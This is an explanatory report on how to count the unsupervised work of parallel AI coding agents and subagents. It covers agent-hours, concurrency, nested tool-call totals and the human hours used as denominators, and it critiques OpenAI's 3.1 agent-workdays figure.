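# Counting the unsupervised work of parallel AI agents and subagents

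## What changes when one person runs many agents?

An AI agent is a system, built around a language model, that pursues a task by using tools in a loop, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Software engineers were the first to use agents at scale. Anthropic's Claude Code is a coding agent, and OpenAI designed Codex for software development before people used it for other office work. As recently as 2025, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), many of the most sophisticated agents still worked in a single conversation. Now one person can run several agents at once, and each of those can start others. This makes it harder for people such as employers and safety researchers to count how much work AI systems do without supervision, because the usual measures suit one agent and one user.

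### One agent and one small task

Suppose an online shop prints the wrong date on invoices for customers overseas. A programmer opens a coding agent and asks it to fix the error. The agent searches the code for the part that produces invoices, reads two files, runs the existing tests, changes a line and runs the tests again. Then it stops and reports what it did.

Each of those steps is a tool call, which is one action an agent takes through software, such as reading a file or running a command. The fix took six tool calls, which together with the model's reasoning between them make up one turn. A turn is everything an agent does between a human message and the next time the agent stops. An agent may stop because it has finished, because it has a question, or because the person interrupted it. If the programmer asks for a new test that would catch the same error next year, a second turn begins.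 Both turns belong to one session, which is a continuing conversation between a person and a top-level agent (one that a person started directly), along with any work that agent delegates to other agents.

Software makers use the word "turn" in two ways. In Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, as in this report, human input marks the start and end of a turn. But Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, a description of the open-source agent OpenDev, uses the word for a single pass through the agent's loop. By that definition, the invoice fix might take half a dozen turns. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude Code, describes a limit on "agentic turns" that appears to have the narrower sense too. Turn counts from different products may therefore measure quite different things.

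### Three arrangements

The simplest way to run many agents is to start several top-level agents yourself. While the first agent works on the invoices, the programmer opens a second session to update an old software library and a third to write documentation, switching between windows as each agent needs her input. According to Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code*, working this way meant keeping a row of terminal tabs and an overloaded mental list of what to deal with next. Codex gives each stream of work its own thread. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex use, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) explain that a person can follow progress across threads and step in where an agent needs clarification, review or correction.

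A background agent is a top-level agent that a person leaves to work while she does something else. The software may be the same as for an agent she watches. A watched agent can become a background agent in a second, when she turns to her email, and the record of its tool calls would look no different. Claude Code has a screen for background agents that, according to Anthropic, lists every background session by its state and puts those that need her near the top. She can see that an agent is still working without reading anything it has written.

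One person can also run many agents through an orchestrator, which is an agent that divides a task, starts other agents to do the parts, and combines their results. The agents it starts are called subagents. In an example from OpenAI's *Subagents*, a person asks Codex to review a proposed code change on six points, including security, bugs and maintainability, with one agent for each point. Codex starts the six agents, waits for all of them and returns one consolidated response, so six agents work between the person's message and the reply. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, reported in March 2026 that coding agents widely supported this pattern.

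Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* divides the options more finely, by who coordinates the work, and includes two more elaborate versions of the plain orchestrator. In an agent team, a lead agent assigns tasks and the members message one another directly. In a dynamic workflow, a script holds the plan, runs many subagents and checks their findings against each other. For counting, both resemble the orchestrator because a person starts one thing and software starts the rest. The arrangements can also be combined. For example, three background agents can each have their own subagents.

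A subagent running in the background is different from a background agent. When Claude Code runs a *subagent* in the background, it means only that the parent conversation continues in the meantime. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that subagents work within a single session, while background agents are independent sessions that the person can monitor from one place.

### How a subagent works

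An agent starts a subagent through a tool call. In Claude Code, the tool is called "Agent". The parent agent writes an instruction, for instance to find every place in the shop's code that formats a date and list the ones that ignore the time zone. Anthropic explains that this instruction is the only information the parent passes to the subagent. If the programmer mentioned twenty minutes earlier that the shop had just moved to a new payment provider, the subagent won't have that information unless the parent included it in the instruction.

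The subagent then works in its own context, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. That context starts without the programmer's conversation or the files the parent has read, but it usually includes the subagent's own standing instructions and the project's general rules. The subagent also has its own tools, which can be more limited than the parent's. For example, a subagent that reviews documentation might have tools for reading and searching but not for editing. Within those limits, the subagent runs the same loop as any other agent, perhaps over dozens of files, and sends back a final message. Its searches, dead ends and test output stay in its own context.

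A major reason to use subagents is to keep their intermediate work out of the main conversation. Logs and rough notes tend to bury the information that matters in a long conversation, a problem that OpenAI's *Subagents* calls "context pollution". A subagent does this noisy work separately and returns a summary. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* compares subagents to browser tabs, in which one can follow a tangent without losing the main thread. Subagents usually start without the main conversation's history, but Claude Code can also start a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation so far. Like other subagents, a fork returns only its final result.

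Subagents can start their own subagents. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default allows up to three layers of them below the main conversation. A reviewing subagent, for example, can start a separate agent to verify each fault it finds. In an ordinary terminal session, only the topmost subagent's summary reaches the main conversation, and the main agent may condense it again in its reply. The programmer may therefore read an account of third-layer work that has been summarised as many as four times.

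In Claude Code, she can look further by opening a subagent's transcript. When a background subagent needs permission for a tool call, the request appears in her main session with the subagent's name. OpenDev, by contrast, does not save subagents' messages with the session, Bui reports. She also may not know that there are subagents to check, because Claude Code can start one without being asked. Codex did so only on an explicit request, according to OpenAI's guide as of May 2026.

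So the summary may be all she sees, even where the product would show her more. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, an engineer's guide to working with agents, Osmani (2026) calls the resulting bad habit "summary substitution", in which the agent's account of its work replaces a review. Osmani recommends asking for the same evidence that a fully manual review would use, such as the changed lines, test results and logs. That seems right, but someone still has to read this evidence, and every agent adds more of it.

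### Where single-agent measures go wrong

The common measures of unsupervised work record how long an agent runs before it stops, how many tool calls it makes per human message, or how often the person steps in. Osmani recommends several, including the mean time between interventions and the longest successful unattended run. These measures suit the invoice fix because a single agent worked on one thread. Elapsed time was the same as the agent's working time, every tool call came from that agent, and one person could in principle have watched the whole run. None of this holds with many agents, which creates three faults in the measures.

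**Overlapping time.** If three agents all work from 10:00 to 10:30, half an hour passes, but the agents do an hour and a half of work in total. A report that gives "hours of agent work" is hard to interpret unless it says which of these it means. Johnston and colleagues add up overlapping turns, so one user's total for a day can exceed 24 hours. A unit such as the agent-hour, one hour of activity by one agent, makes it clear that overlapping time is added up. Anthropic points out that subagents tend to shorten turns because they let more work happen at once, so the length of a single turn can fall even as the amount of work rises.

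**Nested actions can be counted twice.** When an orchestrator starts a subagent, the parent's record shows one tool call, while the subagent's record may show forty. Some totals for the parent already include those forty, so adding the subagent's own record counts them twice. Leaving out every subagent's record is no safer, since the parent's one call may stand for most of the work. Working time can also be overcounted, because a parent waiting for a subagent can look busy for the whole period. Sometimes there is no record of which agent started which. Many customers build their own agents on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic says it has no reliable way to group their separate requests into sessions.

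A measure that assumes each agent has the user's full attention counts the same attention more than once when she runs several agents. Suppose a programmer running five agents sends them no messages for twenty minutes. The measure counts those twenty minutes five times, although she can't read five streams at once and may have been away from her desk. Even with one agent, we can only guess whether she was reading, and with five the guess is much less reliable. Approvals and interruptions are better evidence because they show that she did something, but they don't show how much she read beforehand, and careful reading that ends in no objection may leave no trace. How many agents a person can follow is an empirical question that we can't settle from logs of the agents' activity.

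Johnston and colleagues expect counts of active users, chats and messages to become less informative as agents spread. They suggest tracking measures such as running time and concurrency, the number of agents active at once. These are better measures if whoever collects them deals with the faults above.

### Three meanings of "autonomy"

People often describe all of this as a growth in AI autonomy, but they use the word for at least three different quantities: how much work a person has delegated, how long each agent goes without human input, and how far each agent decides for itself what to do and how to do it.

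The amount of work delegated to agents, the time they run without human input, and their freedom to make decisions can vary independently. A programmer might set forty agents to rename a variable, each in a different file and each for two minutes. That is a fair amount of delegated work, but no agent runs for long or has anything to decide. An agent that checks overnight whether a website is still up runs for many hours without human input but has almost no freedom. An agent that gets ten minutes to choose the design of a new payment system before reporting back has a great deal of freedom, though it does little work and runs only briefly without human input.

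Writers define autonomy differently. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish it from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on the agent's tools. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator, but does so continuously and without supervision, has low agency and high autonomy. Osmani complains that debates about autonomy confuse how far a single agent may go with how well a person coordinates many. Anthropic says it uses the word somewhat informally, to cover both operating independently of human oversight and making one's own decisions.

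The measures discussed here are the amount of delegated work and the time without human input, and both can be measured by counting hours and actions. Measuring how freely an agent makes decisions requires judging what each action meant in context, and attempts so far are rough. Anthropic had its model Claude rate individual tool calls from 1 to 10, based on whether the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions or operating independently, and treats the scores as useful for comparison rather than as precise measurements.

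"Amount of work" here means how long the agents ran and how many tool calls they made. The research organisation METR measures something different when it gives the length of task that a model can complete: it estimates how long a person would need for the same task. If an agent finishes in ten minutes what would take a programmer a day, the count of agent time is ten minutes.

"Human input" must likewise come from a human. Feng and colleagues, however, allow an agent's "user" to be another AI, so on their definition an orchestrator is the user of its subagents. A subagent whose orchestrator corrected it every minute would then have a closely involved user, even if no person had looked at the work all afternoon. Claude Code's permission rules draw a more useful distinction here. A subagent treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal direction for the task, but Anthropic specifies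 that no message from any agent counts as the person's approval.

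## How are agent-hours per human-hour calculated?

Agent-hours per human-hour is the total time that all agents were active, in hours, divided by the number of human-hours. Calculating it requires a start time and a stop time for every stretch in which an agent was active. For a top-level agent, each stretch is one turn. Whoever does the counting must also decide whether an agent is active while it waits, for instance for a slow test or for permission to run a command.

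### The formulas and a three-agent morning

Let n(t) be the number of agents active at time t. The measures are then:

| Measure | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Total agent-hours | H = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ | Add up the active time T of each of the k agents |
| Covered time | C = length of the union of all active intervals | Time on the clock with at least one agent active |
| Mean concurrency | M = H ÷ C | Average number of agents active while any agent was |
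| Peak concurrency | P = largest value of n(t) | Most agents active at the same moment |
| Agent-hours per human-hour | R = H ÷ L | L is the number of human hours in the same period |

Suppose the programmer at the online shop runs three agents one morning, and none of them starts subagents. Agent A works from 9:00 to 11:00, B from 9:30 to 10:30 and C from 10:00 to 12:00.

| Period | Active agents | n(t) | Agent-hours |
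|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:30 | A | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9:30–10:00 | A, B | 2 | 1.0 |
| 10:00–10:30 | A, B, C | 3 | 1.5 |
| 10:30–11:00 | A, C | 2 | 1.0 |
| 11:00–12:00 | C | 1 | 1.0 |

The last column adds up to 5 agent-hours. Adding by agent gives the same total (2 + 1 + 2). If the two sums differ, an interval is missing from the log or counted twice. At least one agent was active throughout 9:00 to 12:00, so covered time is 3 hours. Mean concurrency is 5 ÷ 3, or 1.67, and the peak is 3.

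The rule about waiting changes the total even in this example. If A spent twenty minutes of its two hours waiting for the programmer to approve a command, a count that excludes waiting gives 4.67 agent-hours.

Covered time leaves out gaps. If C had run from 1:00 to 3:00 p.m. instead, the total would still be 5 agent-hours, but covered time would be 4 hours, mean concurrency 1.25 and the peak 2. Covered time can't exceed 24 hours in a day, so mean concurrency is at least the day's agent-hours divided by 24. Johnston and colleagues found that OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent turns in an average day, so their mean concurrency was at least about 3.

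Peak concurrency is the most fragile of these measures. Three agents overlapped for half an hour in the example, but the peak would have been the same if they had overlapped for one second. Johnston and colleagues therefore count two turns as concurrent only if they are in different threads and overlap for more than 30 seconds. Weekly and daily peaks also aren't comparable, because a person's peak for a week is at least as high as her peak on any day of that week.

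### Paid, present or attended hours?

The ratio also needs a count of human hours, and there are at least three reasonable ways to count them. Suppose A, B and C are the only agents the programmer runs that day. Her employer pays her for 8 hours. She is at her desk for the 3 hours in which the agents work, and she spends 50 minutes of that time reading, directing or checking their work.

| Human hours | L | Agent-hours per human-hour |
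|---|---|---|
| Paid | 8 hours | 0.63 |
| Present | 3 hours | 1.67 |
| Attended | 50 minutes | 6.0 |

The highest ratio is almost ten times the lowest, even though the agents did the same work. A published ratio is therefore close to meaningless unless the publisher says which human hours were counted.

The right denominator depends on the question. Paid hours suit an employer who wants to know how much agent activity comes with its payroll, and the employer already has them on record. Present hours are better for judging whether someone was around to step in, and attended hours for judging how thinly a person spread her attention. Attended hours are the hardest to get because an observer has to estimate them from traces such as messages and approvals.

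The ratio for present hours equals mean concurrency here only because the programmer was present for exactly the covered time. If she had gone to lunch at 11:00, the ratio would have been 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5, but mean concurrency would have stayed at 1.67.

Work outside office hours increases the difference between the two. Say she starts a fourth agent as she leaves, and it runs from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. The day's total rises to 13 agent-hours, and the ratio becomes 1.63 for paid hours, 4.33 for present hours and 15.6 for attended hours. A reader of "4.33 agent-hours per hour present" might picture her at her desk with four agents running, but she never had more than three running at once and was at home for the whole of the longest run. It's better to report the 5 agent-hours with her present separately from the 8 with her absent.

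For a longer period or a group of people, the ratio is total agent-hours divided by total human hours. Averaging daily ratios doesn't work, because an agent may run on a day with no human hours, such as a Saturday, and that day has no ratio. The group must also be defined, because the ratio depends on whose hours are counted. If four members of a ten-person team run a total of 40 agent-hours in a day, and everyone is paid for eight hours, the ratio is 0.5 when the whole team's hours are counted and 1.25 when only the four agent users' hours are.

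### OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays

OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August. Before June, the agents' total runtime was lower than total human labour, so the ratio was below 1.

The ratio is the time that coding agents ran across the whole research organisation, in eight-hour units, divided by the organisation's human labour, in workdays. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, converts this ratio to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human workday.

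The eight-hour unit is a little misleading because agents can run around the clock. One agent running for 24 hours counts as three agent-workdays. A ratio of 3.1 is roughly what OpenAI would get if each researcher had one agent running day and night on every working day, or three agents running only during office hours.

OpenAI leaves several things unstated, and the largest is how it counted human labour. It refers to a "standard 8 hour workday", which suggests nominal hours rather than measured ones. If OpenAI counted one workday per researcher per day, and researchers in fact worked ten hours, the ratio per hour worked would be about 2.5. The ratio for attended hours would probably be much higher than 3.1, since few researchers can spend the whole day reading what their agents do. (Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, repeats the figure as OpenAI's finance chief and gives its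 basis as a "Stanford 8-hour workday", presumably a slip for "standard".)

OpenAI also doesn't say whether the runtime includes subagents, though it does include them in a separate count of how many agents each researcher runs at once. Jungco reports that the 3.1 figure covers subagents, but cites another outlet, MLQ, for this. OpenAI doesn't explain whether an agent counts as running while it waits for an experiment to finish or for a person to reply.

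The usage data cover "most, but not all" use of coding agents, so the true total is somewhat higher. "Researcher" means any member of the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

OpenAI updated its figures on 18 November in a second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) reports that daily runtime now averaged 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad …* (2026) specifies that this figure is per *calendar* day, which includes weekends. If researchers work five days a week, the August figure of 3.1 per workday is about 2.2 per calendar day. The increase since August is then closer to 2.6-fold than to the nearly twofold increase found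 by comparing 5.7 with 3.1 directly. This estimate also assumes that OpenAI counted the same people and the same agents both times.

The older statement about June is consistent with the new series. Infobae reports an elevenfold increase since May, which puts May at about 0.5 agent-workdays per calendar day, or 0.7 per workday under the same assumption.

### Why 3.1 agent-workdays are not the output of 3.1 people

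*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026, in *Fortune*) describes the 3.1 as more than three days of "research output" from agents for every day that human researchers work. OpenAI's figure doesn't support that description, because it measures only how long agents run. In an hour, an agent might do what would take a person all day, or it might do nothing useful. As an estimate of how many researchers the agents are equivalent to, 3.1 could therefore be too low as easily as too high.

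Agents spent some of the runtime on work that failed or needed human help. In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI estimated that by October, agents completed 35% of tasks of that size on their own. A count of runtime necessarily includes the time agents spent on the other 65%.

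*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes an experiment by a team centred at Princeton. The team gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of credit and computing power, and six days for each paper. In OpenAI's unit, each six days of continuous running would be 18 agent-workdays. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Two cases are very few, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach, but the experiment does show that many agent-workdays can end in a paper its reviewers won't accept.

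There are signs that OpenAI's researchers got more done. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, and the rise coincided with wider use of Codex. But OpenAI points out that its computing power grew a lot over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. METR (2026) describes a similar difficulty in measuring how much of the progress in the models themselves came from AI's contribution to research, since one must also estimate what human researchers and additional training compute contributed, which can't be done from runtime.

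### The same total from very different work

Even as a measure of activity, a total leaves out how the agents spread it over the day. Here are three ways to reach 8 agent-hours:

| Pattern | Covered time | Mean concurrency | Longest run | Results to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for 8 hours | 8 hours | 1 | 8 hours | 1 |
| Sixteen agents at once, 30 minutes each | 30 minutes | 16 | 30 minutes | 16 |
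| Sixteen agents in a row, 30 minutes each | 8 hours | 1 | 30 minutes | 16 |

All three have the same ratio of agent-hours to paid hours, but they need different supervision. If an agent working alone for eight hours misunderstands its instructions twenty minutes in, it can build on that mistake for another seven hours and forty minutes before anyone looks, compared with ten minutes in a half-hour run. But sixteen short runs can contain sixteen separate mistakes, and when they all finish together, the person has sixteen results waiting at once.

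Reporting mean concurrency distinguishes the first pattern from the second, but not from the third. The lone agent and the sixteen agents in a row both give 8 agent-hours, 8 covered hours and a mean concurrency of 1. They differ only in the length of individual runs, so a report should give the distribution of run lengths alongside the total.

The median run length doesn't show how much of the agents' time went to long runs. If a day has 100 runs, of which 90 last two minutes and 10 last three hours, the median is two minutes, but the three-hour runs account for 30 of the 33 agent-hours, or 91%. A good report would include the number of runs, the median, a high percentile, the longest run, and the share of agent-hours from runs longer than some threshold, such as an hour.

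Totals also hide differences between people. Ten people average 3.1 agent-workdays if each runs 3.1, or if nine run 1 each and the tenth runs 22. OpenAI's research organisation is probably closer to the second case. In mid-August, its median researcher used a little over $600 of model output a day at OpenAI's customer prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Spending doesn't directly measure runtime, but a gap of more than ten to one suggests the typical researcher ran well under 3.1 agent-workdays.

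Johnston and colleagues found the same kind of gap among engineers at other organisations. The average engineer produced 26.8% of their output on Codex and the rest on ChatGPT. Yet Codex accounted for 88.3% of these engineers' combined output, because those who used it used it so heavily. The combined figure therefore does not show what a typical engineer does.

### What makes agent-hours rise and fall

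Agent-hours can change a good deal while the amount of useful work stays the same.

One cause is the idle loop. A researcher might ask an agent to watch a training run overnight. The agent reads the log, waits five minutes and reads it again, 96 times in eight hours. If waiting counts as activity, this adds eight agent-hours, though the model was busy for only a few minutes. The monitoring may be useful, and a company would have to pay a person to do it, but it isn't comparable to eight hours of writing code. An agent that repeats the same failing command until someone notices also adds hours without producing anything. OpenAI lists monitoring runs among the uses of agents that grew notably between January and August, so waiting may make up part of the 3.1, but OpenAI doesn't break down runtime by type of work.

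Slower models also add agent-hours. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Writing 60,000 tokens for a task takes 20 minutes at 50 tokens per second and 10 minutes at 100, so the slower model has twice the agent-hours for the same result.

Retries have a similar effect. If each attempt takes t hours and succeeds with probability p, and the agent tries until it succeeds, the expected time per finished task is t ÷ p. OpenAI estimates that its agents' unaided success rate on tasks of two to four human hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. With one-hour attempts, those rates would mean 4.3 agent-hours per finished task in March and 2.2 in October. The actual reduction is hard to know because an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again, which the formula ignores, and because OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks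 they delegate. Still, it is fairly clear that better agents need fewer hours for the same result. Friar similarly writes that better models can complete a customer's task in fewer attempts.

Faster hardware could sharply reduce the agent-hours counted for the same work. Friar reports that Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI designed to run models, produced answers 1.7 to 3.6 times faster than the commercial systems in a test on three public models. OpenAI planned to start using it by the end of 2026. If agents spent all their time waiting for the model, a speed-up of 1.7 would reduce 3.1 agent-workdays to 1.8, and a speed-up of 3.6 would reduce them to 0.86. The larger speed-up would bring the ratio back below 1, where it was before June.

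In practice the drop would be smaller, because a faster chip for the model doesn't speed up the tests and experiments that agents run. If the model accounts for a share m of an agent's time and becomes s times faster, agent-hours fall to H × (1 − m + m ÷ s). If m is one half and s is 3.6, agent-hours fall from 3.1 to about 2.0. People would probably also give faster agents more to do, which would push the total back up.

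All this makes a rise in agent-hours easier to interpret than a fall. When agent-hours rise while models get faster and more reliable, as seems to have happened at OpenAI in 2026, delegated work has probably grown more than agent-hours have, unless agents also spend more of their time waiting. When agent-hours fall, people may be delegating less, or the same work may be taking less time.

### Tokens and estimated human time

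Counting the tokens that the models produce avoids some of these problems, as does estimating how long a person would have needed for the same tasks.

| | Agent-hours | Tokens | Estimated human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faster model | Lowers the total | No effect | No effect |
| An agent that waits | Raises the total if waiting counts | Little effect | No effect |
| A failed attempt | Raises the total | Raises the total | No effect if each task counts once |
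| Main source of error | Unclear rules on what is active | Differences between models | The estimate itself |

Software records tokens exactly, and counts from agents running at the same time can be added together because tokens don't measure time. But a token doesn't represent a fixed amount of work. One model may write more than another for the same task, and different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Including the text a model reads can also raise the count substantially, since an agent may reread a long conversation at every step. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the median user in its research department produced 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but this doesn't mean they did 56 times as much research.

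Multiplying tokens by their price gives a cost, which is useful for budgets, but a price change or a switch to a more expensive model then looks like a change in work. The median OpenAI researcher's daily usage rose about fourfold, from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Average runtime per researcher grew about 2.6-fold over roughly the same period, on the five-day assumption above. These figures don't contradict each other, because a median and an average can grow at different rates, but a reader's idea of how fast the work was growing would depend on which one they saw.

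Estimated human time comes closest to measuring how much work the agents took on, which is what people usually want to know. Johnston and colleagues had a language model read a sample of requests to Codex and estimate how long an experienced person would need for each without AI. In December 2025, 35.4% of active individual users sent at least one request estimated to take a person an hour or more. By May 2026, that share had risen to 70.2%, and the share who sent at least one eight-hour request had risen from 2.1% to 25.6%. Counts of agent-hours can't show this kind of change, because a harder task may take an agent no longer than an easy one.

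The estimates are rough. The sample was 0.1% of individual accounts, from people who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, and OpenAI describes the results as "directional rather than exact". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also got rough estimates when it used language models to judge how much engineering effort went into contributions to a code repository. It had no comparison with engineers who worked without AI, and it found the models' estimates so noisy that it took the median of several and sorted the results into broad groups.

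An estimate of human time also depends on whether it counts the work people requested or the work agents completed successfully. Suppose a person would need six hours for agent A's task, twenty minutes for B's and three hours for C's, and C's result turns out to be wrong. The programmer delegated 9 hours and 20 minutes of human work that morning and received 6 hours and 20 minutes of it, from 5 agent-hours. Johnston and colleagues' figures describe requested work. OpenAI's success rates help estimate completed work, because they show how often agents finish tasks of a given size. The programmer may not have saved six hours on A's task, since she might have left it undone if an agent couldn't do it.

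For questions about supervision, the advantage of agent-hours over both alternatives is that they are in the same unit as a person's attention. An agent might take all day or a few minutes to use a million tokens or finish a task that would take a person eight hours, and the faster it works, the less chance a person has to notice a mistake and step in.

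## How can nested tool calls and subagent time be counted once?

When a tool call starts a subagent, the subagent's own calls are nested under that call, and any of them may start another subagent. A run therefore forms a tree with the top-level agent at the root, and a correct total counts each part of the tree once.

### Inclusive and exclusive totals

Programmers faced this problem long before AI agents. To find the slow parts of a program, they use a profiler, a tool that times each function (a named piece of a program) while the program runs. Suppose the online shop's function for producing an invoice takes 10 seconds, 8 of them spent waiting for another function to format the dates. The invoice function's inclusive time, which includes the functions it calls, is 10 seconds. Its exclusive time, which leaves them out, is 2 seconds. Adding the two functions' inclusive times gives 18 seconds,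 because the 8 seconds of date formatting are counted twice. Adding their exclusive times, 2 and 8, gives the 10 seconds that the program ran.

The same distinction works for agents. Let E(v) be the number of calls that agent v made itself, and I(v) the number that v and all the agents below it made. Then:

I(v) = E(v) + the sum of I(c) for every subagent c that v started

Adding up the exclusive totals (E) for all the agents gives the top-level agent's inclusive total (I), which is the total for the run. Adding up the inclusive totals overcounts, because it counts each call once for the agent that made it and once more for every agent above that one. A call by a subagent in the third layer, the deepest that Claude Code allows by default, is counted four times.

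### Seven ordinary calls and three subagents

Suppose the programmer asks an orchestrator to find and fix every date error in the shop's code. The orchestrator makes 7 ordinary calls, such as searches and edits, and 3 calls that start subagents for the invoices, the customer emails and the sales reports. The subagents make 20, 15 and 25 calls. At least four counts of this run are possible:

| Count | How it arises | What it is good for |
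|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 + 3 | The orchestrator's own activity |
| 70 | 10 + 20 + 15 + 25 | Checking the log; counting every action, including delegation |
| 67 | 7 + 20 + 15 + 25 | The amount of work in the whole run |
| 127 | 67 + 20 + 15 + 25 | Nothing |

The top-level count of 10 is right for questions about the orchestrator, such as how much of its effort went into delegating, but it misses 60 of the run's calls. Counting from a saved OpenDev session would probably produce this undercount, because the session doesn't include the subagents' messages.

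The count of 70 is the one to compare with the log when looking for missing records. It also suits an employer who wants to count every action the agents took, because starting a subagent is an action that someone might want to restrict.

As a measure of the amount of work, 67 calls is better than 70, because starting a subagent doesn't change the shop's code or find any errors. If the orchestrator had divided the same 60 calls among thirty subagents instead of three, the log would contain 97 calls rather than 70, though the work on the code would be the same. A count that includes the starting calls goes up whenever an agent splits a job among more subagents. It's simplest to report 67 calls and mention the 3 starts separately.

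The 127 comes from adding the orchestrator's inclusive total to the subagents' totals, which it already contains. A reader can do this by mistake when adding up a table column that lists the orchestrator's inclusive 67 in one row and each subagent's total in its own row. The error grows with each level of nesting. If one of the sales-report subagent's 25 calls starts a checking agent that makes 12 calls, the correct count is 78, but the inclusive totals add up to 161.

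A single tool call can leave several records. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's record of a tool call has two more beneath it, one for the wait for permission and one for the execution. Counting all three could turn 70 calls into 210. Claude Code can also log each call's result as a separate event. This event shares an identifier with the call's main record, so an analyst can match the two and keep one.

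The count also needs a rule for rejected calls. Claude Code logs no result for any rejected call, so counting results gives the actions agents carried out, while counting permission decisions also includes those they only attempted. Either method is defensible, but their totals can't be compared with each other.

### Time, with and without waiting

The same run took 40 minutes of wall-clock time. The orchestrator worked for 10 minutes, started all three subagents at once, waited 25 minutes for the last of them to finish, and then spent 5 minutes combining their results. The subagents ran for 15, 20 and 25 minutes.

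| Figure | How it arises | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| 100 agent-minutes | 40 + 15 + 20 + 25 | How long agents were open, including the waiting parent |
| 75 agent-minutes | 15 + 15 + 20 + 25 | How long agents were active |
| 40 minutes | 10 + 25 + 5 | How long the programmer waited |

The 75 agent-minutes are the right measure of unsupervised work, because the orchestrator did nothing while it waited. The 100 agent-minutes are useful for planning capacity, because a waiting agent may still take up memory on the programmer's computer or count toward any limit the software sets on open agents.

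The job ran without human input for 40 minutes, the length of its critical path (the longest chain of steps that had to happen in order). Reporting it as a 75-minute unsupervised run would be wrong, because an error at the start had at most 40 minutes to do damage before the programmer saw the result.

Counting waiting time also raises mean concurrency from about 1.9 (75 ÷ 40) to 2.5 and peak concurrency from 3 to 4, though one of those four agents was idle. Each further layer of subagents can add another idle parent. As an illustration only, if waiting parents made up the same share of OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays as in this example, the active total would be about 2.3.

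### How to find the parent's own time

A parent agent's exclusive time is its total time minus the time when at least one subagent was running. Here, at least one was running from minute 10 to minute 35, so the parent's exclusive time is 40 − 25, or 15 minutes. A profiler's usual method of subtracting the sum of the children's times would give 40 − 60, or an impossible −20 minutes, because it subtracts overlapping time more than once.

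Even this correction is right only if the orchestrator was idle while its subagents ran. In Claude Code, the parent can keep working while a subagent runs in the background. If the orchestrator had spent 10 of those 25 minutes editing files, its own active time would have been 25 minutes and the total 85 agent-minutes. The four agents' start and end times would have been the same in both cases.

A better method is to measure each agent's active time separately, then add the totals. An agent is active while it waits for the model's response or runs an ordinary tool, but not during calls that only wait for subagents. One agent can do several things at once, so any of its active periods that overlap are merged. OpenDev, for example, can run a batch of tool calls in parallel, according to Bui. An agent that runs three one-minute tests at once has been active for one minute, whereas three agents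 that each run one of those tests make three agent-minutes.

These periods can include waits for permission. Suppose the sales-report subagent spent 6 of its 25 minutes waiting for the programmer to approve a command. Its active time was then 19 minutes, and the total for the run falls from 75 minutes to 69. The orchestrator's call that started the subagent also includes those 6 minutes, so subtracting the wait from both agents removes it twice.

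Claude Code makes this mistake easier by using one field name, `duration_ms`, for different quantities. In a tool call's main record, the field covers both the wait for permission and the execution. In the separate event for the call's result, Anthropic defines it as execution time alone. Two analysts could therefore both use `duration_ms` from the same run and get results that differ by the time people took to approve tool calls.

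### Only human input ends an unsupervised run

Counting the tree correctly doesn't determine where a run begins and ends. A language model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "assistant". The role gives a message's place in the conversation but doesn't necessarily identify who wrote it. When the orchestrator starts a subagent, the orchestrator's instruction appears where a person's request usually would, so the log may label it "user".

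A naive count then gives four human messages in the example instead of one, so logged calls per human message fall from 70 to 17.5. If the analyst sorts the log by time, the 40 minutes without human input become runs of 10 and 30 minutes, because the clock restarts when the orchestrator sends its instructions. An orchestrator that started a new subagent every five minutes would never seem to run unsupervised for more than five minutes, even if the programmer was away all night.

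METR used its own staff's Claude Code transcripts to estimate how long they had spent on their work. It warns that when people have Claude Code start new agent sessions, messages written by the model may look the same as messages typed by a human. METR checked 100 random "human-typed" messages from its most advanced user, found no obvious mistakes, and concludes that the problem probably didn't affect its results much. That seems fair for METR's data, but finding no mistakes in 100 messages is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. The check also relied on the checker recognising messages from a model, which may be hard if they look the same as human ones.

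Only human input should end an unsupervised run. Human input includes a person's messages, answers to an agent's questions, decisions on permission requests, and interruptions. Instructions from an orchestrator, reports from a subagent, and prompts from a script don't qualify. This fits Claude Code's rule that no message from an agent counts as the person's approval.

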